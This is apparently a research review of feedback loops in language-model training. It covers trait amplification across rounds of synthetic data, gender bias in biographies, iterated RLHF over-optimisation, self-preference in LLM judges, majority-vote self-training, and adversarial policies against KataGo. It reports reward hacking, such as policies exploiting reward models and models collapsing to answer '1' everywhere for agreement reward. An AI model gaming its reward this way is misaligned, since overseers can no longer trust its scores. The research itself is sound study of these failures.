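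Roe and colleagues planted a trait in a model by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples that a language model had written. This seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. Its answers became the whole training set for the next model, which was trained from the original parameters, so the trait could pass between rounds only through the text. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, but its scores did not affect the training. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in the fourth round or later.

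Few runs met that standard. The lucky trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth round. Larger samples gave steadier results. The bliss score barely moved with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and in other runs it lasted for 20 rounds without growing.

Drift would make small samples behave this erratically. If half of a model's answers have a trait and each round copies 30 of them, the share after four rounds has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so a 15-point rise would not be unusual. With 1,000 answers a round, the standard deviation is 3 points. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly a model showed a trait, whereas the drift model counts how often the trait appears. But drift alone should raise a trait about as often as it lowers it, and growth was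 rare here. Roe and colleagues suggest that each fresh model loses some of the trait because it copies its predecessor imperfectly.

A repeat of the experiment used free-standing documents instead of chat answers, to imitate on a small scale how one model's web text ends up in another model's pretraining data. Across four models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. In the clearest examples, the trait grew with 30 documents per round and stayed level or decayed with 50.

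Most of the amplification in the chat experiments also failed to replicate. The researchers reran four cases in which a trait had grown, ten times each, with new random numbers. Starting from the same seed model, sycophancy grew again in five of ten reruns and the luck trait in none. When they also retrained the seed model, no rerun reproduced the growth. One would expect this after selecting the most extreme of many noisy runs. The document results held up somewhat better. Several runs still amplified the trait after changes to the batch size or learning rate, though in most it decayed.

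When a trait grew in these two settings, it usually ruined the model. The lucky model scored nearly the maximum by its last round, when its answers were mostly lucky emojis. A developer would notice that quickly, but a harmful trait could still do damage before the text became incoherent.

### A gender gap in biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) started with a model that already associated some professions with men and others with women. They trained this model, Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion parameters), on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model write a new set of biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds.

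The researchers produced the new text in two ways. In "seeded" generation, the model saw the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a human biography and wrote the rest, so on average nearly half of the text was still human. In "few-shot" generation, it saw three complete human biographies as examples and wrote an entirely new one. Neither loop is closed, because human text from the same fixed collection influences every round.

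To measure the bias, the researchers showed the model biographies of real people and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each of the 28 professions, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. They combined the differences as a root mean square so that gaps in opposite directions couldn't cancel out. The table shows this combined gap in percentage points, with and without resetting the parameters before each round. In the control, the model kept training on the original human biographies.

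| Training text | Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | Carried over | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Seeded | Reset | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Seeded | Carried over | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Few-shot | Reset | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Few-shot | Carried over | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

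Every run on model-written text has a wider gap than the control in every round, and this result looks solid. The trend over rounds is much less clear. In the seeded run with resets, the gap fell by three points in round three and rose by four in round four, although the procedure did not change. The paper reports no repeat runs or error bars, so the difference between 17.9 points with resets and 19.4 without could easily be due to chance.

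The figures for individual professions show real growth in the gender gap, but also a lot of noise. In the seeded run with carried-over parameters, the model was 9 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones at the start, and 43 points better after five rounds. The gap in favour of male attorneys grew from 21 points to 49. But for people who work as models, the gap favoured men by 7 points at the start, women by 21 in round four, and men by 24 in round five.

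The few-shot run with carried-over parameters ended almost where it began, at 13.5 points, but the gaps for individual occupations again changed a lot. The gap for attorneys disappeared, while the gap for nurses grew from 9 points to 29 and the gap for teachers from 1 to 25. The model also became worse in general, scoring about 25% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing on this four-option exam covering many subjects.

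Proskurina and colleagues argue that fairness gets worse before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first seeded round with carried-over parameters supports this, because the gap widened by nearly three points while the MMLU score hardly moved. After five rounds the score had dropped from 42% to 32%. Synthetic text probably didn't cause most of that drop, since the control fell too, to 35%.

The researchers' other evidence is weaker. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, fell from 16.1 to 10.6 over the five seeded rounds. But they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the text had become easier to predict. Two further bias tests gave conflicting results. The SoFA score doubled, but on CrowS-Pairs the model chose the stereotypical sentence 58% of the time at the start and 56% at the end.

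### Why the two experiments differ

Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. Roe and colleagues compare each model with a seed model that has already learned the trait from synthetic examples, and ask whether more copying strengthens the trait. Proskurina and colleagues compare theirs with a model trained on human text, so they also count the change from human to model-written text as amplification. In the seeded run with resets, that change accounts for the whole effect, since the gap was 17.5 points after one round and 17.9 after five. Roe and colleagues would call this result idempotent.

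The kind of trait may also matter. A planted trait is absent from the original model, so every reset removes it and the model has to learn it again from the next training set. The gender gap was already 10 points in the original model, before it had trained on any biographies, so resetting the parameters restores that bias.

The experiments also differ in the amount of training. Roe and colleagues mostly used between a few dozen and a thousand examples per round, on models with up to tens of billions of parameters. Proskurina and colleagues used nearly 28,000 biographies and updated every parameter of a far smaller model. The larger set should reduce sampling noise, but it also gives a small, consistent distortion in the text more chance to affect the model.

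One possible source of such a distortion is the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Proskurina and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.9. This raises each word's probability to the power 1/0.9, or 1.11, and rescales, so likely words become slightly more likely. If each model copied the text perfectly, five rounds would raise the original probabilities to the power 1.69, and a word with a 70% chance against a single alternative would end up at 81%. This mild sharpening involves no reward. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because it should build up over the rounds even with resets, and the seeded run with resets shows no such build-up.

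The two experiments differ in all of these ways at once, so they can't show how much each difference contributes. A useful test would be to plant a trait in one copy of a model, find an existing bias of similar strength in another copy, and put both through the same loop.

### Always preferring the newest model

Roe and colleagues found much more reliable amplification when they added a preference. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. DPO has the same target as the penalised RLHF objective. In each round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, without anyone judging their content. This rule simulates users who always favour a model's newest habits, and the loop is closed once the trait is planted.

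When each round continued from the previous round's parameters, the planted traits grew under a wide range of settings, in some runs until the model showed them as strongly as it could. The judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most of the lucky runs, although sentences in the examples became very short. The text's variety at first increased along with the trait, so the model was not simply getting stuck on one answer. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying setup they tested, because the model still appeared to work.

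Resetting the parameters before each round mostly eliminated the trait's growth. The only exception combined a large training set with a constant learning rate, and even there the trait stopped growing after the second round. The researchers recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another.

It is tempting to read this as a general rule that resets stop amplification. The mathematics of DPO doesn't support that. With unlimited data, pairs of this kind reveal how much more likely each answer is under the latest model than under the original, and the logarithm of that ratio acts as the reward. Suppose there are only two possible answers, one with the trait and one without. Let s be the amount by which the log-odds of the trait have risen since the original model. Training each round to the exact solution would then give

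$$s_{t+1}=\frac{1}{\beta}\,s_t \quad\text{(reset)} \qquad\qquad s_{t+1}=\Big(1+\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)s_t \quad\text{(carried over)}$$

At β = 0.1, which Roe and colleagues used in some runs, s would grow by a factor of 10 each round with resets and 11 without them, so both loops should diverge.

Real training on a few hundred pairs stops far short of the exact solution. With resets, each round moves the model roughly the same short distance from the same starting point, whereas without them each round begins where the last one ended and the distances add up. If this explanation is right, resets work because each round is brief, and a developer who trained much longer in each round might lose the protection. The exception with the large training set and constant learning rate is consistent with this explanation, though it is only one configuration.

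### Four rounds of RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, a judge evaluates the answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies what happens when developers repeat the whole procedure, collecting new labels and training a new reward model each time. Over-optimisation might shrink as the new labels correct the reward model's errors, or the policy might find new errors to exploit.

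The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. In each round, the policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one. The researchers trained a new small reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight repeats of every setting except one, which had four.

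To detect over-optimisation, they tested the policy on 2,000 new instructions every 300 steps and compared the small reward model's score with the gold model's. The KL penalty did little to constrain the policy because its weight was only 0.0001. Even a KL divergence of 200 from the reference policy reduced the reward by only 0.02 points.

In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model stayed above zero at the same KL divergence, and their gold and proxy scores were much closer together. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some over-optimisation remained in every setting. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the two scores instead of just their averages, the distributions still diverged as the policy moved far from its starting point.

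Repeated labelling helps because the next batch of comparisons includes answers that exploit the current reward model's errors. Suppose the small reward model overrates answers that open with a compliment. The policy learns to open with compliments, and in the next round the gold model ranks those answers below plainer ones. The new reward model can then learn from these comparisons not to overrate compliments.

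The researchers varied three parts of the procedure:

| Design choice | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest labels only, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or all labels so far | Using all labels worked best |
| Reward model | Newest only, the average or lowest score from all rounds' models, or a model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70 million parameters; with 160 million, combining scores came close to using all labels |
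| Starting policy | Original model, last checkpoint, or a blend of the last round's starting and final parameters | Original model was the most reliable |

Using all labels seems to help mainly because there are more of them. By round four, training on all labels used 4,000 comparisons, while the other options used 1,000. The equal-sized sample drawn from every round did only slightly better than the newest labels alone. Separating the effect of repetition from the effect of extra labels would require comparing four rounds with a single round that has all 4,000 labels from the start.

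This can be reconciled with Hardt's finding that keeping old data slows recovery from a bias, because Hardt's old data include text from a biased model, treated as if it were correct. Wolf and colleagues' old labels are as accurate as the new ones, because the gold model's preferences never change. Developers who collect labels over several years can't assume that their old labels are still as accurate as the new ones.

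The choice of starting policy had the largest effect. Policies that continued from the last checkpoint over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Results improved every round when training used an equal-sized sample of labels and restarted from the original model. Blending the parameters also gave steady improvement on average, but it did not recover the runs that had over-optimised most. Restarting discards whatever the policy has learned, which limits how far it can improve.

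Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. This loss could also make the labels less useful, since the gold model can't penalize flattery if every answer opens with a compliment. Adding old comparisons in which neither answer flatters doesn't help, because the reward model learns only from differences within a pair.

The experiment therefore tests a half-open loop, because the gold model supplies an outside signal every round. The results show that a small reward model can come to match the gold model more closely, but not that repeated RLHF corrects the judge. If the gold model favoured long answers, the policies' answers would get longer and their gold scores would rise, which would count as progress in this experiment. Human labellers disagree with one another, get tired and change their minds, so they would probably give a less consistent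 signal than one fixed model.

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that even labels given purely for quality can strengthen an unwanted trait if the policy's better answers tend to have that trait.

Four rounds is also a short time to look for a slow bias. If each round multiplies the odds of a trait by 1.5, as in the earlier example, a trait that starts at 1% reaches only 5% after four rounds, a rise that would be hard to distinguish from noise in most of these experiments. Wolf and colleagues defend their small policy by citing earlier work on single-round RLHF, in which policy size didn't change the shape of the over-optimisation curve. It is unknown whether that holds when the rounds build on each other, and their own larger reward models did better than the smaller ones.

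### Human selection when two models share data

When a single model trains on its own outputs, letting people pick their favourites for the next training set raises the average reward, at least in theory. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, ask whether this still holds when two models train on each other's outputs as well as their own. Each model has its own users, who may want different things. Both models can train on real data, unselected model outputs and outputs that users selected.

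They first prove that the pair settles at a single stable point if both models train on a large enough share of real data. Under the same conditions, the effect of synthetic data on each model's final alignment with its users is at most proportional to the synthetic share. They also find that, with two models, adding more human-selected data to one model's training set can shift that stable point and leave that model's own users less satisfied.

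For example, suppose a caption model and an image model learn from each other. People select captions for clarity, which makes the captions one point clearer but three points shorter. The image model adapts to the shorter captions, and its pictures then push the caption model towards vaguer wording, which lowers clarity by half a point for every point of lost length. Clarity gains one point directly but loses one and a half through the image model, so it settles half a point below where it started, even though every selected caption was clearer than the alternatives.

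Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same reversal with their own example of a caption model and an image model. With the numbers they chose, the models are linked so strongly that repeated retraining would move them away from the stable point. Their theorem assumes that the pair converges, so the example doesn't meet its conditions. The reversal doesn't depend on this problem, because it also occurs in the simpler case above, which does converge.

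The researchers also tested the idea on two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. They used formulas based on colour to simulate users, who preferred warm tones for one model and cool tones for the other. In each round, half of each model's training images were real and half were selected model outputs. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the warm model's 8,000 training images and ran the system to round 54, by which point the parameters had almost stopped changing.

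The extra selection made the warm model's images warmer when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. Above 30%, adding selected images made the results less warm. When the models relied heavily on each other, neither produced images that its users liked much, and extra selection made little difference.

This is good evidence that selection can backfire, but not necessarily through the indirect route in the caption example. As the cool model's share grew, more of the additional "selected" images came from a model whose users wanted the opposite colours. Training on more of these images should make the output's colours cooler even without complicated feedback. The extra images also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, which could have affected the outcome.

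The language experiment was more extreme because it used no real data, but its results were less dramatic. Zhang and colleagues took two copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, and trained each only on the other's synthetic data. Both models improved on the other's kind of input, but their scores on their own tasks didn't change much. The summariser, for example, had learned from short texts, and little of what it learned carried over to long articles. An evaluation limited to each model's intended task would have missed most of the change.

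## Experiments in which the model grades itself

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, a separate gold model graded the policy's answers. Developers can also let the model being trained, or a copy of it, grade the answers. People still supply the prompts, but the loop is closed for the answers because nothing outside the model indicates which ones are good.

### How much models prefer their own answers

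A model that grades its own text may overrate it, but picking its own answer over a rival's 70% of the time isn't enough to show bias. A fair judge would pick the model's answers just as often if they were better on 70% of the prompts.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate bias from quality by comparing each model's verdicts with those of outside judges. They write the probability that a judge picks its own answer as

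$$P(\text{own answer wins}) = \sigma(\delta + b)$$

where δ is the real difference in quality, b is the bonus the judge gives its own text, and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. An unbiased judge has b = 0. The self-preference score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), which is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate they deserve.

To estimate the deserved win rate, the researchers combined the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The combined verdict matched human annotators on 74 of 100 test comparisons. Each judge saw both answers in both orders, and the researchers capped answer length to reduce the advantage of longer answers.

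Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, a slight self-preference by the raw measure. The outside judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so if anything Qwen underrated them.

Small models had much higher scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct favoured itself by 41.7 percentage points more than the outside judges did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. With 500 prompts, 2 points is about the size of the sampling error. The 41.7 points are hard to interpret because random judging could produce a similar score. If a tiny model deserves to win 8% of its comparisons with a much larger one but picks winners at random, it will choose itself about 50% of the time and score about 42 points without any preference for its own text.

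The score can also understate bias in a model that nearly always wins. The outside judges preferred QwQ-32B's answers 92.4% of the time, and QwQ-32B preferred them 93.0% of the time, a gap of 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the figures were 60.2% and 62.8%, a gap of 2.6 points. In log-odds, the gaps are almost the same, about 0.09 and 0.11.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) address the coin-flipping problem in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models, had two strong models score every answer from 0 to 10, and tested for self-preference only on pairs whose scores were within 0.25 points of each other. They excluded any judge that picked the better answer less than 80% of the time when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. To remove general preferences about style, they also subtracted a baseline measured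 on comparisons that didn't include the judge's own answers.

Among the judges that passed, more capable models were not reliably fairer, and some of the most capable strongly favored their own answers. This suggests that the apparent improvement with size in Chen and colleagues' results comes partly from larger models being better judges in general. The equal-quality pairs are only roughly equal, though, because the two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average when judges were asked to compare specific qualities one at a time instead of giving an overall verdict.

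Some of the preference seems to be for a familiar style. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style, the base Llama-3.1-8B model's score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

These measurements compare a model's answers with another model's, but in a self-grading loop both answers usually come from the same model. They are therefore weaker evidence about training than they may seem. If the model gave all its own text the same bonus, the bonus would cancel out. It affects training only if it is larger for some of the model's answers than for others, such as those in its most typical style.

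### Self-rewarding training

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 70B using the model's scores of its own answers. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a prompt and scored them according to written grading instructions. The scores determined which answers became the preferred and rejected examples for DPO. After three rounds, the model ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following leaderboard.

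The researchers also found that the model became better at grading. This was the method's main attraction, because an ordinary reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, whereas a model that grades itself could in principle keep improving at both generating responses and grading them.

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a weak test of that hope, because another language model does the scoring. Yang, Hu and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that model judges tend to score long answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. If the trained model and the leaderboard's judge share this bias, a rising score may partly reflect longer answers. Three rounds are also too few to show where the gains would stop.

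*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. Grading a whole solution is hard for the model that wrote it, because the misunderstanding that caused a mistake may also keep the model from noticing it.

A DPO-trained model can grade an answer with a written score or with its implicit reward, which measures how much training has raised the answer's probability. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares the two over three rounds of DPO and proposes making them agree. Using the implicit reward alone would come close to Roe and colleagues' rule of always preferring the newest model. Fu and colleagues' guarantees, discussed earlier, concern a third kind of self-reward,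 an answer's log-probability, so they don't apply directly to written scores.

### Rewarding agreement

Math problems allow a simpler kind of self-grading because their answers usually end in a number that a program can compare. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times. Nine attempts end in the wrong answer, 12, and seven end in the right answer, 15.

Under the self-consistency reward, each 12 earns its share of the attempts, 9/16 or 0.56, and each 15 earns 7/16, or 0.44. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then converts each reward r into an advantage:

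$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{s}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward of the 16 attempts, 0.508, and s is their standard deviation, 0.062. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Many systems use a majority-vote reward instead, which gives 1 to attempts that match the most common answer and 0 to the rest.

| Final answer | Attempts | Self-consistency reward | Advantage | Majority-vote reward | Advantage |
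|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 9 | 0.56 | +0.88 | 1 | +0.88 |
| 15 (right) | 7 | 0.44 | −1.13 | 0 | −1.13 |

The self-consistency rewards differ by 0.125, but dividing by the standard deviation widens the gap to 2. With only two different answers, the advantages are the same as under a majority vote. With either reward, the update makes the wrong answer more common and the right one rarer.

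If the model gives the wrong answer with probability 9/16, the next group of 16 answers will have a wrong majority about 60% of the time, a tie 17% and a right majority 22%. Some updates will therefore help by chance, but on average the wrong answer becomes more likely, and each increase in its probability makes another wrong majority more likely.

With three or more different answers, the two rewards can produce different advantages. Suppose that of 16 attempts, seven give one wrong answer, three give another, and six give the right one. The self-consistency reward gives the right answer an advantage of 0.09, because six is just above the average level of agreement. The majority-vote reward gives it −0.88, the same as the less common wrong answer.

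This is the sharpening described earlier, which *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves for a majority reward. Sharpening can also raise accuracy. If the nine attempts had been right, repeating the update would move the model's accuracy from 56% towards 100%.

### When majority votes help

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the test questions by majority vote, without seeing the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models tested, scored 46.7% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, before this training.

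According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, by Wilson, Huang and Huang, the accuracy of this model's majority answer over 64 attempts rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. The average accuracy of a single attempt also ended above 66.4%. If training had only made the model give its original majority answer to each problem more often, single-attempt accuracy could not have passed 66.4%, so training on some problems must have helped with others.

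Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, grading its answers once by majority vote and once against the correct answers. Each step used 256 problems, with 16 attempts at each. In similar Qwen models, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change that a batch update made to the answers to that problem. In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, yet the update still raised the expected share of correct answers on 82% of those 76.

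This seems to happen because wrong majorities tend to be wrong in different ways, so most of their errors cancel across a batch, like the randomly reversed rewards in the theory section. Correct majorities reinforce methods that also work on other problems. Wilson and colleagues also tested the model on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, on which its majority answer had been wrong. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it got 13 of them right.

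Training on votes still worked less well than training on correct answers. On all of MATH-500, single-attempt accuracy rose by similar amounts, 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. But the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with correct answers. Training on votes mainly taught the model to give reliably, in one attempt, answers it could already reach by majority vote.

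The benefit also depends on how good the model already is at the task. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), 30 steps of test-time training raised a Qwen model from 54.2% to 70.5% on MATH-500, but only from 2.2% to 5.2% on SynLogic, a set of logic tasks. A model that solves 2% of problems rarely produces a correct majority answer to learn from. Results on Qwen models may also overstate the method's benefit, since Wilson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that these models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

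An average gain can hide losses on individual problems. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. The model learned to solve some problems, including some for which its initial majority answer was wrong. It made no progress or got worse on others, which the paper attributes to repeated rewards for a wrong majority answer.

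### What happens when training continues

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes for much longer. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 attempts at each. They tested the model on separate competition problems and compared it with a copy trained on correct answers.

With two of the three training sets, majority votes worked about as well as correct answers during the main training runs. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the model at first improved as fast as the copy trained with correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps at about twice its starting level, which was about 75% of the copy's final accuracy. Then its accuracy collapsed while its reward for agreement suddenly rose. By step 1,200, it was responding to every question with incoherent text followed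 by the answer "1".

Ending every attempt at every problem with "1" is an optimal policy when the reward is agreement between attempts, because the attempts then agree perfectly. A model could also reach perfect agreement by learning mathematics so well that all its attempts are correct, but giving the same answer everywhere is much easier.

A model may still be able to solve problems when this collapse begins. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two answers from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the right formula for a question about a spinning wheel and again answers 0. Both answers earned the full reward because every other attempt at each question also ended in 0.

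*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, by He, Zuo and colleagues, tests whether better settings prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of attempts per problem. Early on, vote training matched or beat training with correct answers on three competition tests. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

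The researchers also compared five rewards based on the model's agreement with itself or its confidence, and these failed in different ways. Majority voting was among the slowest to decline. Rewarding the probability of the whole text made answers too short, because each additional token lowers the total probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. A self-grading loop can therefore lengthen or shorten answers, depending on how the developer measures confidence.

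He, Zuo and colleagues tested the effect on single answers by training a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using one of the uncertainty-based rewards. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. The researchers propose using the time to collapse to judge which models are worth training, since the test needs no answer key and used about a fifth of the text generation.

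### Why small training sets are safer

He, Zuo and colleagues trained a self-grading model on problem sets of different sizes for 600 steps each. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but consistently learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. In another test, they trained it on 32 problems for which nearly all of the model's initial majority answers were wrong. The model became confident in those wrong answers, yet it still improved on separate competition problems.

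Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with a small set of problems, the model eventually gives the same answer on every attempt at each problem. Every attempt then earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the problem no longer affects the parameters. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, so training keeps pushing the model toward a shortcut that works for all of them.

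Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this into a mathematical model. Each of N problems has two possible answers, which we can call plus and minus, and the log-odds of plus on problem i are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The parameter u_i affects only problem i, while v affects all of them, with strength λ. In a real network, v could be a general tendency to answer "1". Each problem contributes only 1/N of the training signal to its own parameter, but v collects a contribution from every problem. Suppose chance gives v a slight tilt towards plus. More groups then have a plus majority, and training on those majorities tilts v further. At the same time, each problem is sharpening towards its own favourite answer, and once it is confident enough it resists the shared tilt. A larger N slows the separate sharpening without slowing the growth of the shared tilt, so beyond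 a critical number of problems the shared answer wins:

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \,\ln\!\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

Here δ is the size of the initial random tilt, a is the initial log-odds of each problem's favourite answer, F(a) is the speed of sharpening at that point, and F* is the maximum speed. With three attempts per problem, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the favourite answer. When λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the critical number is about 900 problems if the model starts out giving its favourite answers 62% of the time, and about 8,000 if it starts at 73%. With the same values, a small shared tilt dies out if the model starts above 79%, no matter how many problems there are.

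Ding confirmed these predictions in simulations and also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, by majority vote. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse, which is good evidence for the mechanism. However, the formula underestimated how often the Transformer collapsed, partly because training changed how strongly problems influenced one another. Using the formula to choose a safe number of problems for a large language model would therefore be risky.

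Timing may explain why Ding's result appears to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that errors on different problems cancel. Wilson and colleagues studied at most 20 steps, and the cancellation was not quite complete even then. The errors in different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.40 for the updates from correct answers. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than a random walk would. A shared bias that reinforces itself could be barely detectable at step 20 and dominate by step 1,000.

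### Ways to delay the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues took the majority votes once, from the original model, and kept them as fixed labels. This made training much more stable and gave similar accuracy. With fixed labels, answering "1" to every problem earns a reward only where the stored label is 1. However, wrong labels are never corrected, and the model can't benefit from better votes as it improves. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, but training on them moved the parameters much less in the direction that training on correct answers would.

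Training on the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse during three passes through the data. The researchers could choose these problems without an answer key by keeping those with the strongest initial agreement. This fits Ding's model, in which problems the model is confident about resist the shared tilt. Stopping training early also works, and a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point. That sample is a small outside signal, though the model never trains on it.

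Other methods make agreement harder to obtain. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), three Qwen models declined sharply under majority-vote training, while a version that also compares answers to rephrased questions remained stable. An answer that depends on a quirk of the wording is less likely to win both votes. But a model that always answers "1" would still agree with itself on every rephrasing, so training could still find that shortcut. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a majority answer only when the consensus is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. This would avoid rewarding the wrong answer in the nine-to-seven split above, but offers little protection if 15 of the 16 attempts make the same mistake.

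Ding tried a bonus for varied answers across a batch, which directly penalises giving the same answer to every problem. In the small Transformer, the bonus prevented that failure, but another shared pattern replaced it and accuracy still suffered.

A more promising approach is to have the model grade something that is easier to check than to solve. He, Zuo and colleagues used Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking a combination takes only a little arithmetic, whereas finding one requires a search. The model wrote solutions and judged whether each was correct. Its judgements became less accurate around step 200, when the policy began to exploit them, but then recovered, and the share of puzzles it actually solved kept rising. Instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

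He, Zuo and colleagues class this as an external reward, because the rules of arithmetic determine the right verdict. But the model still produces the verdict. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with only one of the two grading prompts they tried. Running the arithmetic in a program would remove that weakness.

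## Self-play experiments in language tasks and games

The self-grading experiments mostly used problems from existing datasets. In self-play, the model's habits also affect what it practises on. Games are the simplest case, because their rules provide a reliable outside signal.

### What self-play missed in Go

KataGo is an open-source program for the board game Go that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses these to look ahead through possible continuations. Training makes the network imitate the search's choices and predict the winner of each game. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

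Self-play might remove a program's weaknesses, since the program always faces an opponent as strong as itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like Go means a strategy that no opponent can exploit. To test self-play in practice, they trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see or change its parameters.

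The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hard-coded rule and trained another adversary, which captured a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. It won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and 72% against the unpatched version at 10 million visits.

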